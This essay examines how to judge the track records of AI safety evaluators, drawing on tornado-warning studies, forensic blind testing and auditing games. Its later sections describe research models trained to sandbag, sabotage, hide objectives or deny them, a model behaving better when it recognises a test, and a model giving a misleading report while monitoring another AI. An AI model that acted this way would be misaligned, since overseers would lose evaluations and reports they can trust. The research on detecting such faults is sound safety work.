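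Denrell's example of deserved fame is Nate Silver, who correctly predicted the result in all 50 states in the 2012 US presidential election. Silver mostly agreed with other forecasters but was more precise, and anyone could check his 50 predictions. The state results weren't independent and many were easy to call, so his record was much weaker evidence than 50 independent successes, though he still had many chances to be wrong.

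A researcher could fill the gap by listing everyone who made a correct extreme call in a given survey, then comparing their next 20 forecasts with those of colleagues who had been equally accurate before that call. The list would have to include people no newspaper mentioned. A company considering hiring a famous evaluator can do a small version of this by asking for every warning the evaluator has given since the famous one, including warnings about problems that never occurred.

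## How false alarms and misses change trust

After Meredith Whitney was right about Citigroup, people trusted her too much on city finances. People can also make the opposite mistake and stop listening to an evaluator after one false alarm or miss. Nobody appears to have measured how much trust an AI evaluator loses after either one. The closest evidence on false alarms comes from tornado warnings in the United States, which the National Weather Service issues, recording whether a tornado followed.

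About three-quarters of these warnings are false alarms, a share the Service calls the false alarm ratio. A useful forecaster can have a high ratio, as Evaluator A did in the earlier example (69%).

### Deaths in places with many false alarms

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes in different parts of the United States from 1986 to 2004. Where the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher, other things being equal. They estimate that a fall in the national ratio over the period reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

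The researchers didn't observe whether anyone ignored a tornado warning. Places where tornadoes are hard to forecast could have more deaths for other reasons, such as flimsier housing. A statistical model can only account for the differences that researchers think of and can measure.

A forecaster who waits for stronger evidence will raise fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and shorter notice had about equally large effects on casualties, so they doubted that the National Weather Service could save lives by trading one for the other. The Service later raised its threshold for warning anyway, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit.

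### What people notice and what they do

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) completed 804 telephone interviews with households about what people had done during 17 tornadoes or warnings between 2008 and 2010. Each interview took place within a month of the event. People in counties with a higher false alarm ratio were less likely to have protected themselves. The results imply that a ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any action, and about 39% lower odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing.

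The people interviewed did not seem to know how unreliable their warnings were. When asked to rate how frequent false alarms were in their area from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although most of the areas had a false-alarm ratio above 50%. The actual ratio did not predict people's beliefs about it once the researchers controlled for other factors, and those beliefs did not predict how people acted.

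One reason may be that the public and the Service mean different things by "false alarm". About 41% of those interviewed took it to mean a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen, and 35% took it to mean a warning given without good cause, which a few of them attributed to lying. Others thought of a siren test, and 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes. The Service doesn't tell the public when a warning was false, so people have to work it out for themselves.

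Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no sign that false alarms made people complacent about tornado warnings. They surveyed more than 4,000 people in 12 southeastern states. On average, people thought 39% of their warnings were false alarms, but the actual figure for their counties was about 88%. The actual rate had no relationship with the rate people perceived, and it didn't predict whether they acted on warnings. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted.

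That last result would be less odd if taking shelter makes people notice false alarms, rather than the other way round, and this could be the case. Someone who has spent an hour in a cupboard under the stairs will remember that no tornado came, while someone who ignored the siren may not have thought about it again.

The figures for false alarms can be set side by side, though the studies measured different things:

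| Study | Difference in false alarms | What went with it |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Actual ratio one standard deviation higher | 12% to 29% more deaths |
| Trainor and colleagues | Actual ratio 10 points higher | 18% lower odds of acting |
| Lim and colleagues | Actual ratio 10 points higher | No clear change (between 6% lower and 15% higher odds) |
| Lim and colleagues | Perceived ratio 10 points higher | 8% higher odds of acting |

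### Why the tornado studies disagree

The two surveys conflict on the effect of the actual ratio. The southeastern surveys found no effect, and their range excludes a fall as large as 18%, so a lack of data alone doesn't explain that result.

The earlier survey's result may be less precise than reported. Everyone in a county has the same actual ratio, so the 804 interviews contain at most 17 different ratios. The researchers' list of controls also does not include storm strength. If the counties with many false alarms had weaker storms that month, people there would have had less reason to shelter. The researchers urge "significant caution" about the result.

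The southeastern surveys have different weaknesses. Nearly all the counties had very high false alarm ratios, and for about 30% of participants, every warning in five years had been a false alarm. If people respond less as the ratio rises from 40% to 70% but hardly notice whether it is 80% or 100%, these surveys could miss the effect. Participants were also recalling what they had done in a past tornado, perhaps years earlier.

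The size of the area used to calculate the false-alarm ratio also matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Simmons and Sutter found similar effects across different areas and periods. Still, a county's ratio is a poor measure of what one household has experienced. The National Weather Service counts a warning as correct if a tornado touches down anywhere in the warned area, even if a family 20 miles away sees only rain. It counts a false alarm if the tornado lands just outside the area, though people nearby may be glad they were warned.

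Frequent false alarms probably do make some people less responsive, but none of these studies shows that a single false alarm does much harm. The closest evidence comes from Lim and colleagues, who asked people how they would react after a false alarm. About 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, and 38% said they would be more likely to second-guess them. People reported much more relief than they had felt during the warning, and no more anger. These answers are only weak evidence of what people would actually do.

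AI companies may be less forgiving than these households. Sheltering from a tornado takes up part of a family's evening, while delaying a release can cost a company millions. A company also hears about each false alarm from the engineers who spent a week looking for the fault, and some of its managers may have wanted to dismiss the evaluator all along. But the company can also read the evaluator's reasons and judge whether the warning was sensible.

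### Misses, and a game about icy roads

There is much less evidence on misses. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues studied both kinds of error in *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015). People who thought their local warnings were inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves in a hypothetical tornado. Their 2013 conference abstract describes a survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions. By matching survey answers to the Service's records, the researchers found that beliefs about accuracy partly reflected what had happened where people lived, unlike in the two surveys above.

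Lim and colleagues summarise this work as showing that false alarms and misses both reduce trust, but the work doesn't establish which reduces it more. The telephone interviews can't establish that either, because only one of those 17 events, in the Bronx, was a tornado that arrived without a warning, and it produced 17 interviews.

A laboratory experiment comes closer to comparing false alarms and misses. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided each night whether to pay for salt on a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the roads froze. A computer aid advised them to salt whenever the chance of freezing exceeded a threshold, which the researchers varied between groups. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but leaves more freezing nights without a warning.

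PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that participants made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was very high or very low. A group whose decision aid gave 38 false alarms in 56 recommendations was less likely to follow the advice than a group that had nine fewer false alarms. But slightly lowering a more moderate false alarm rate made no significant difference to compliance. An evaluator that withholds doubtful warnings to protect its reputation might therefore gain very little trust and miss more faults.

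Participants who were told the probability of freezing as well as given advice made better decisions and were more willing to follow the advice. A night that stays above freezing doesn't contradict a forecast of a 30% chance of ice. Similarly, an evaluator who gives a 30% chance of a serious fault may lose less trust when no fault appears than one who calls the model unsafe. This only helps if the company records the probability, not just the fact that the evaluator gave a warning.

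### Does trust fall faster than it rises?

A good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain, according to four studies in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000). Advisers' reputations formed quickly, and people then revised them asymmetrically. Three of the studies measured how much weight people gave to an adviser's opinion, and the fourth measured how much they would pay for it.

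People also gave advice less weight than their own opinions. Yaniv and Kleinberger attribute this to people knowing their own reasons but not the adviser's. If so, an evaluator who explains why a fault is likely has a better chance of being believed before there is a track record.

It can be reasonable for trust to fall more after an error than it rises after a correct answer. Suppose good advisers are right 95% of the time and poor ones 70%, and a client thinks an adviser is equally likely to be either. One correct answer should raise the client's estimate that the adviser is good from 50% to only 58%, since poor advisers are usually right too. One error should lower it from 50% to 14%, and it would then take about six correct answers to bring it back to 50%. A client who reacted equally to both would be making a mistake.

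When a task is hard, a success should change trust more than a failure. Suppose good red teams find a certain kind of hidden fault 30% of the time and poor ones 5%. If we start with a 50% chance that a team is good, a catch should raise that estimate to 86%, while a miss should lower it only to 42%, because even good teams usually miss the fault. A company used to its accountants being right nearly all the time could easily hold a red team to the same standard and dismiss a good one.

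A company that drops a good evaluator after one unlucky miss stops seeing the work that could change its mind. It could avoid this by giving the evaluator a smaller job alongside another team.

### Arthur Andersen after Enron

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had audited Enron's misleading accounts, is the best-known example of an organization losing trust after a miss. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. In January 2002 Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed a large number of documents about Enron.

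Chaney and Philipich (2002), in *Shredded Reputation*, studied the share prices of Andersen's other clients. Over the three days after the admission, these clients' shares did worse than expected, and the shortfall was larger for clients of the Houston office, which had handled Enron. Chaney and Philipich concluded that investors had lost confidence in Andersen's other audits.

In *The Market Reaction to Arthur Andersen's Role in the Enron Scandal*, Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008) attribute the fall to other causes. Studies of this kind estimate how each share would normally have moved, given the market's overall movement, and treat the difference as a reaction to the news. If the companies also had other bad news in those three days, its effect will be counted as part of that reaction. The Houston result is especially open to this objection because Houston is the centre of the American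 oil industry, and a bad few days for energy companies would look very much like a loss of faith in Houston's auditors.

A fairer test compares Andersen's clients with similar companies in the same industries that used other auditors. Until the two sides agree on such a comparison, the share prices are poor evidence that one famous miss makes people distrust an evaluator's other work.

Even if investors did lose confidence, they may not have been reacting to the miss. They had known for weeks that Andersen had approved bad accounts. In January they learned that its staff had destroyed documents, which is a reason to doubt the firm's honesty and so every report it has written. Clients had another reason to leave in March, when prosecutors charged Andersen with a crime, because a company can't rely on an auditor that may soon close. Andersen stopped auditing public companies that year, so the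 Supreme Court's decision to overturn its conviction in 2005 came too late to save it.

A red team that overlooked a fault may still be the best available. But if it found the fault and left it out of the report to please the developer, an AI company should trust its earlier clean results much less, however skilled its testers are.

### When an AI evaluator has missed something

Suppose a red team tests a customer-service agent and reports no serious fault. Two months later, customers discover that the agent will refund anyone who claims to be a shop manager. To decide whether to hire the team again, the company needs to find out which version the team tested, whether the team looked for this fault, and what its report claimed.

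Even if the model's name is the same, the developer may have retrained it, rewritten its standing instructions or removed a filter since the test. The developer may also have given the agent permission to issue refunds without asking a person, in which case the team could not have produced a false refund during the test. The best check is to try the customers' trick on an exact copy of what the team tested, many times if the fault appears only occasionally. If the copy never fails, there was probably nothing to miss. If the developer didn't keep a copy, nobody may be able to tell whether the team missed the fault, and it would be unfair to hold that against the team. It would also be unfair to blame the team for models it never saw, as Apollo argued about evaluators who test only final versions.

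The team may have looked for the fault thoroughly or barely at all. Its logs might show 2,000 attempts to obtain false refunds, or three. A competent test of limited size will often pass a model that fails rarely, so even a real miss may be weak evidence about the team's skill. It would be more worrying if the logs showed the agent issuing a false refund and nobody had noticed, because the team already had the evidence.

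If the team never tested refunds, overlooking a problem there doesn't count as a miss, but the team may still have chosen its tests badly. Anyone testing an agent that handles money should probably consider fraud. The company should find out who decided what to test. A developer who told the team to test only for offensive language can't fairly complain about refunds, but a team that was free to choose its tests deserves some of the blame.

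The model may also have recognised the test and behaved better than usual. That would still be a miss, though perhaps one any team would have made. If two of three other teams with the same access found the fault, the company has learned something about the team being judged, but if all four reported nothing, it has learned more about how difficult the test was.

A team can make very different claims based on the same work. Suppose it reports that it made 400 attempts over three days and obtained no false refunds, and customers later discover a serious fault in the refund controls. The report would still be true, but a claim that the controls were secure would have been wrong. The team might instead have put the chance of a serious refund fault at 5%. One fault wouldn't prove that estimate too low, but the company could score it along with the team's other forecasts.

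The company should read the team's own report to see what the team claimed, because a developer summarising the work in a system card can easily turn "we found no false refunds in 400 attempts" into "independent testers confirmed that refunds are secure". The team would then take the blame for a claim it never made.

Excusing every evaluator who words its reports carefully is risky. A team could include so many reservations that no later discovery would contradict its reports, and it would keep a perfect record while telling its clients nothing. A company that wants useful reports has to ask for claims definite enough to turn out wrong, and accept that some will.

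## Testing evaluators on models with known faults

Even when an evaluator makes definite claims, a company needs many cases to learn how often it is right, and serious faults may be too rare to provide them. Suppose one model in 20 has a serious fault. An evaluator would have to examine about 200 models to find ten faulty ones in the group, which would take 20 years at ten models a year. If it catches eight of the ten, its catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably consistent with this result) runs from about 44% to 97%. A rival that caught five of ten would have an interval from 19% to 81%, so the company still couldn't be confident which was better.

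The problem is worse in practice, because this calculation assumes that someone eventually finds out which models were faulty. After a clean result, people can go years without knowing whether it was correct.

Deliberately planting faults in models solves both problems. The testers know the right answer from the start, and they can make as many faulty models as they can afford. If an evaluator catches 80 of 100 planted faults, the interval for its catch rate narrows to between 71% and 87%. With natural faults, the same precision would take about 2,000 examinations.

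### Games with a hidden fault

In an auditing game, one team trains a fault into a model and other teams, who don't know what it is, try to find it. Anthropic researchers ran such a game in 2025. Their model's hidden objective was a form of reward hacking, which means earning high marks in training by exploiting flaws in the marking. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. The game showed that people can uncover a hidden objective, but it revealed little about any particular team, because each made only one catch or miss.

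The teams couldn't play again once they knew the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds that auditors vary in skill and that recruiting enough experts for statistically meaningful results is nearly impossible. Anthropic therefore built AI agents that could attempt the same game any number of times. A single agent won 13% of its attempts, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents won 42%. Tools for reading the model's internal activity and searching its training data were key to winning. Outside evaluators often have neither, so even a skilled one might fail this game.

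Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test called AuditBench. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing sources on AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the models not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour.

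With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined the model's internals helped less. A tool meant to make the models more honest reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the models began reporting faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on them.

These results count only catches. Every model had a planted behaviour, and the agent succeeded if any one of its ten guesses was right. Someone who had memorised the list of 14 behaviours could name the same ten every time, without examining any model, and succeed on 71% of the models. That is a higher success rate than the agent achieved with any of its tools.

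### Counting the false alarms

A test has to include sound models to expose an evaluator who habitually raises alarms. The UK AI Security Institute included them in a game about sandbagging, which is when a model underperforms on tests to hide its abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a red team prepared two models that sandbagged and three that didn't. The red team also gave some of the models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages mid-reasoning.

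Given 160 person-hours, the testers correctly flagged one sandbagging model but put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three sound ones. They were confident that only one of the five models should be released, but that model was the other sandbagger. They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed and cleared one sound model, but lost confidence in their earlier catch.

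A game at Anthropic went much better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two sound ones. A researcher who does similar work in the company's real audits sorted all five correctly within two hours, with help from an automated agent. The agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had spotted incriminating behaviour in individual conversations with the other two, but lost this evidence when it summarised about 2,100 conversations.

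| Game | Faulty models caught | Sound models flagged | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, without retraining | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | −50 points |
| UK institute, with retraining | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | −17 points |
| Anthropic, researcher and agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 100 points |

The UK testers were more likely to flag a sound model than a faulty one. You can see this in their discrimination but not in their catch rate, which looks respectable at 50%.

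Five models are far too few to measure anyone's skill, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who flagged models by tossing a coin would sort all five correctly one time in 32. To be 95% confident that an evaluator raises false alarms on fewer than 5% of sound models, a company would need to see it correctly clear about 60 sound models in a row. The two games also differed greatly in difficulty. The UK red team was trying to fool the testers, while Anthropic's saboteurs had no training in hiding their actions, and one of them wrote in its reasoning that its goal was sabotage.

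Larger numbers come from Prasanna, Tay and Westover's *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), which mainly tests whether a model's secrets become easier to discover after a second model has learned from its answers. They gave an AI auditor random selections of a model's answers to questions such as what made it different from other assistants. The auditor had to describe the model's hidden behaviour or conclude that there was none, without seeing a list of possibilities.

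The auditor seemed to do well on faulty models. When the prompt told the models not to deny having goals, the auditor identified at least the topic of the planted behaviour in 80% of samples of 20 answers from the AuditBench models, and in 87% of samples from the models that had learned from them.

It often raised false alarms on sound models. With the same prompt and 50 answers, it correctly reported no hidden behaviour in only 18% of draws for a benign control, which had learned from a model with no planted behaviour, and in 8% for an untrained model. With two gentler prompts, tried only on the untrained model, it was correct in 49% and 53% of draws.

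An auditor that reports something 92% of the time on a sound model can have a discrimination of at most 8 points, even if it never misses a fault. The content of its reports was still useful. On the sound models, it typically described a vague goal of keeping users engaged, which the models had made up when pressed to name a goal. A company could ignore all such reports and keep the more specific ones. But it might then dismiss a real fault, because one of the 14 planted behaviours is a secret wish for users to become emotionally attached.

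These percentages show that the wording of a prompt can change an evaluator's false alarm rate from about half to more than nine in ten, so a rate measured with one method may not apply to another. They can't establish how often the auditor would raise false alarms on sound models in general, because they describe only two sound models, and each model's draws came from the same 200 answers.

Even deciding which models are sound can be difficult. One of the supposedly sound models in Anthropic's game gave a clearly false and misleading report when the auditing agent asked it to monitor another AI. If an evaluator had reported this real fault, a careless scorer would have recorded a false alarm. Evaluators should therefore have to describe the fault they suspect, and someone should check unexpected answers before marking them wrong.

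### Fake bombs and mock crimes

Airports have had the same shortage of natural cases for much longer, because very few passengers carry a bomb. Many use threat image projection, in which software adds an image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. Many countries require it, and airports use the results to identify officers who miss too many threats. Since nearly all the other bags are harmless, an airport can count false alarms too. The principle is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales trace it in *One year later* to suggestions about radar monitors and industrial inspectors that the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed in 1964.

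An officer's score depends on which images the software happens to show. A knife seen edge-on in a cluttered suitcase is much harder to spot than a pistol lying flat in an almost empty one. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends pooling results until there are enough to analyse, using a large and representative library of threats, and accounting for each image's difficulty. A company that gives two red teams different planted faults will have the same problem, so it should give them the same faults or a large random selection.

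The fake threats don't always look real. Officers who rated a representative sample judged that 24% of the images had visible artefacts, such as those left by editing, and that 26% were unrealistic. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn that artificial-looking images could make the system less effective. In a small test with 12 officers, the method of merging the threat into the bag's image affected how often they spotted it.

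Forensic laboratories have tried to make their proficiency tests undetectable. Examiners usually know when they are being tested, and may be more careful as a result. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022) note in *Blind testing in firearms* that such tests may not represent actual casework. In September 2015 the Houston Forensic Science Center began putting mock cases into its toxicology section's normal workload. According to the center (2015), by December analysts in three of its nine disciplines did not know whether they were working on a real case or a test.

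By the end of 2018, analysts in six sections had completed 901 mock cases, all satisfactorily, and had recognised only 51 as tests. If the cases were independent, this suggests a failure rate below about one in 300 on cases like these. No auditing game for AI evaluators has measured a failure rate with anything close to that precision.

The firearms results show how a perfect record can hide a weakness. Between December 2015 and June 2021, examiners in the study by Neuman and colleagues made 570 determinations in 51 blind cases, and none was unsatisfactory. But in 40.3% of the comparisons that had a definite answer, they called the evidence inconclusive. That may often have been the right response to poor evidence, but an examiner who gives no answer can't give a wrong one. An AI evaluator can avoid errors in a similar way by filling its reports with reservations. A test should count these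 non-answers separately from catches and misses.

The difficulty of the test cases also matters. CSAFE (2025), an American research centre for forensic statistics, describes how Houston put 376 fingerprints into 144 blind cases over two years. Researchers then measured the quality of the prints to see whether it had affected the examiners' conclusions. Without such a measure, a laboratory can't tell whether an examiner is overcautious or was given smudged prints.

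Houston's totals cover only blind cases, so they can't show how much examiners change their behaviour when they know they are being tested. The change could be large for AI evaluators. A team in an auditing game knows that somebody has probably hidden something, so it is likely to search harder and suspect more than in ordinary work. This may be one reason the UK testers flagged so many sound models.

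A company could copy Houston by including a model with a planted fault among an evaluator's real jobs. The evaluator would have to agree that some jobs will be tests, without being told which. Otherwise it might publish an alarming report about a model the company never meant to release. An evaluator with only a few days of access per model might reasonably object to spending them on a test.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

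Planting a fault can leave traces that make it unrealistically easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 models that had been given further training on a narrow subject. The researchers compared each model's internal activity with that of the original while both processed unrelated web text. The differences over the first few words of text often revealed the subject of the training. An AI agent with this information did more than twice as well at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

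An evaluator with access to a model's internals, and to an earlier version of the model, could therefore score well by detecting traces of the training that planted a fault, instead of the fault itself. Minder and colleagues mostly removed these traces by mixing unrelated material into the training, although this sometimes weakened the planted behaviour. The UK red team instead trained harmless habits into some of the sound models, so the testers couldn't succeed just by noticing that a model had received additional training.

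The method used to plant a behaviour can greatly affect how easy it is to detect. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) made 61 small models using seven methods and tried to read the planted behaviours from the models' internal activity. The method strongly affected how easily they could do this, even after they allowed for how strongly each model showed the behaviour, and more realistic methods often made it harder. AuditBench's models varied in a similar way. With the same 14 behaviours, and averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest combination of planting and concealment, but only 22.2% with the hardest. The same evaluator's reported success rate could therefore more than double depending on which figure was quoted.

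Planting a fault clumsily can also damage a model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden rules. These models kept an average of 86% of the original model's score for ordinary conversation, but scored only 47% on a measure of how closely their written reasoning resembled the original's. Some could no longer explain their decisions, so an evaluator could learn nothing by asking them to.

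This damage may make some faults harder to find. In a separate set of 19 models, Wang and colleagues found that a common tool for reading internal activity worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76), so an evaluator who relied on that tool might do worse on badly made test models than on real ones. Wang and colleagues recommend checking each planted model for lost abilities and unnatural output, and blending it with the original model to undo some of the damage.

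The UK game's faults may have been harder to detect than natural ones, because the red team designed them to defeat the testers. In an earlier practice game, where the red team made little effort to hide anything, the testers' methods mostly worked, though they missed one sandbagging model. Taylor and colleagues also point out that training a model directly to sandbag removes a clue, since a model that decided for itself to underperform might reveal the plan in its written reasoning.

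A company should therefore judge a score by how hard the faults were to find. An evaluator that misses planted faults that are easier to find than natural ones will probably do badly on natural ones too, while failure against a skilled opponent is easier to excuse. The UK testers' poor result is a good reason to doubt that they could catch deliberate deception, but a weaker reason to think they would miss an accidental fault.

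### Learning the test

Evaluators can prepare for any test they have seen before. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that they developed their agents on the game they later used to score them, which may have inflated the scores. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 models from AuditBench. AI evaluators may have read about a published test during training, so Prasanna and colleagues used an auditor whose training data ended before AuditBench came out.

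The remedy is to keep the faults secret and replace them after use. The people who plant them should be independent of the evaluator. A company can still use a public set such as AuditBench to compare tools, but it shouldn't hire an evaluator based only on a score from that set.

Secrecy won't help if skill at finding one kind of fault doesn't carry over to another, and AuditBench provides some evidence that it often doesn't. When the agent received summaries of conversations from a separate red-teaming program, its success at noticing that a model deferred to users who were wrong rose from 17 of 64 attempts to 41, but its success at noticing a model's hidden concern for animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. A test that included only one of these behaviours would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other. A company should therefore include many kinds of fault in its tests and look at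 the catch rate for each, as well as the average.

Some evidence suggests that methods that work on planted faults can also work on faults that were not created for a test. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently have the information. The researchers checked answers to 90 questions against more than 1,500 facts. Several methods that had worked on artificial test models also made these models more truthful, and the strongest worked on larger models too. No method eliminated the false answers.

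This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which subjects the models censored. An evaluator usually has to discover what is wrong as well as get the model to reveal it, and AuditBench's agent often failed to discover what was wrong even when it had good evidence. For example, it had summaries that described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but mistook this for flattery. The censorship was also deliberate, so the results may not apply to accidental faults.

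Nobody appears to have checked whether the evaluators who find the most planted faults also find the most natural ones. A company could test this by giving all its evaluators the same planted faults and keeping their scores with their reports on real models. Whenever a natural fault was found, the company could check whether the evaluators with the best scores had been more likely to catch it. Natural faults are rare, so this would take years for one company, but several companies could get an answer sooner by pooling their records.

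## Track records, auditor assignment and pay: what has been tried

Pooling evaluators' records is worth the trouble only if people who were accurate in the past tend to stay accurate, as they do in political forecasting at least. Starting in 2011, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament in which five research programmes competed to give the best probabilities for events such as a clash between China and Japan or a change of leader in Zimbabwe. The organisers scored the answers to more than 200 questions, and the Good Judgment Project won.

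### Forecasters who stayed accurate

Each year the project moved the best 2% of its forecasters into elite teams of 12 and called them superforecasters. Some of the experts it consulted beforehand expected them to slip back towards the average, as they would if they had only been lucky. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the superforecasters did not slip back at all the following year. This is compatible with the earlier figure that about 70% kept their status, since someone can drop out of the top 2% and still be far better than most.

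The project gave its best forecasters able teammates and the flattering title of "superforecaster", either of which could have improved their work. Tetlock and colleagues say they don't know how well these people would have done without the label, or how well ordinary forecasters would have done with it. Teamwork and prediction markets raised accuracy by roughly 10% among the project's other forecasters. Some of the superforecasters' sustained accuracy may therefore have come from how the project treated them. A company that picks an evaluator for a good record should be careful about changing the conditions in which the evaluator earned it.

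Another study from the project measured how much a group forecast improves when accurate people count for more. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, had 535 volunteers state probabilities for 113 events while trading on them. The researchers then combined the stated probabilities, adding one refinement at a time. Their Brier scores run from 0 to 2, so halving them puts them on the scale used so far:

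| How the researchers combined the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of everyone | 0.142 |
| Only the most recent fifth of forecasts | 0.125 |
| The same, with more weight for people with good records | 0.109 |
| The same, with the result pushed towards 0% or 100% | 0.105 |

Using people's track records reduced the error by 13%, about the same as raising the probability on the correct answer from 64.7% to 67.1%. Past accuracy may account for only part of this because, according to a caption in the paper, this step also favoured people who updated their forecasts often.

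Dana and colleagues gave the forecaster with the best record 10,000 times the weight of the one with the worst, yet the gain was modest. Averaging many people had probably cancelled much of the error already. A company that hires a single evaluator doesn't get that benefit, so it may have more to gain from choosing well. Discarding outdated forecasts helped about as much as using track records, which is a reason to be wary of last year's report on a model that has changed since.

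### Short-term forecasts and long-term fears

The people in those studies forecast events that happened within months. Many AI evaluators are more concerned about catastrophes that may be decades away or may never come, and being good at short-term forecasts might not help with predicting those.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various risks gave probabilities for events up to 2100. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by then at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts that had already come due, in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

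Both groups underestimated AI. On four benchmarks, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems actually achieved, and the experts gave 24.6%. The superforecasters gave AI an average 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Across all the questions, including those on other subjects such as climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. People's accuracy was not clearly related to how worried they were about extinction.

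The Olympiad result favours the experts, with a likelihood ratio of 3.7, but the benchmarks don't vindicate worried people's forecasts of extinction. All four benchmark questions depended heavily on how fast AI would improve, so they are closer to one case than to four. Someone can also be right about the speed of progress and wrong about whether it leads to extinction, which depends on what the systems try to do and how people respond. The check gives no good reason to trust either camp's figure for 2100, and it suggests that a company shouldn't use a record on next year's questions to settle an argument about the end of the century.

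### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Unlike forecasters in a tournament, who have little reason to distort their answers, auditors have an obvious reason to do so when their clients choose and pay them. The best experiment on what to do about this took place among factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

The state required many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system for two years and kept the rest under the old one.

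Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly. Independent engineers later repeated a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors typically reported emissions just under the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the researchers' own measurements showed 59%. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters reduced their emissions.

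The plants that got the new rules were chosen at random, so the package as a whole almost certainly caused these improvements. The experiment can't show how much each measure contributed, because no plant got random assignment without central pay, or re-measurement without either. Re-measurement could have caused most of the improvement, since an auditor who invented ten readings would have had only an 11% chance that the engineers re-measured none of them. But an auditor who no longer needed to please the plant would have had little reason to invent readings. The bonus came only in the second year, so it can't have caused any earlier improvement. Comparing the two years wouldn't isolate its effect, because other things also changed, including the auditors' growing experience of being checked.

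Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more truthfully on the plants under the new rules than on the plants that still chose and paid them. This makes it harder to identify honest auditors from their records, because the same auditor's record differed between the two systems. A record for AI evaluators should therefore state who picked the evaluator and who paid.

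The fall in pollution also depended on the regulator. Plants had a reason to clean up because an honest report could lead to penalties from the regulator, which mostly pursued extreme cases. If nobody can penalise an AI company for what an evaluator finds, truthful reports may change its behaviour much less.

### What AI companies could borrow

Re-measurement would be the easiest of the Gujarat measures to adopt. A developer could keep an exact copy of the model, and a second team could rerun a random fifth of the evaluator's tests on it. The second team would catch invented or careless results but would be less likely to catch an evaluator who had avoided the awkward tests, so it should also run some tests of its own.

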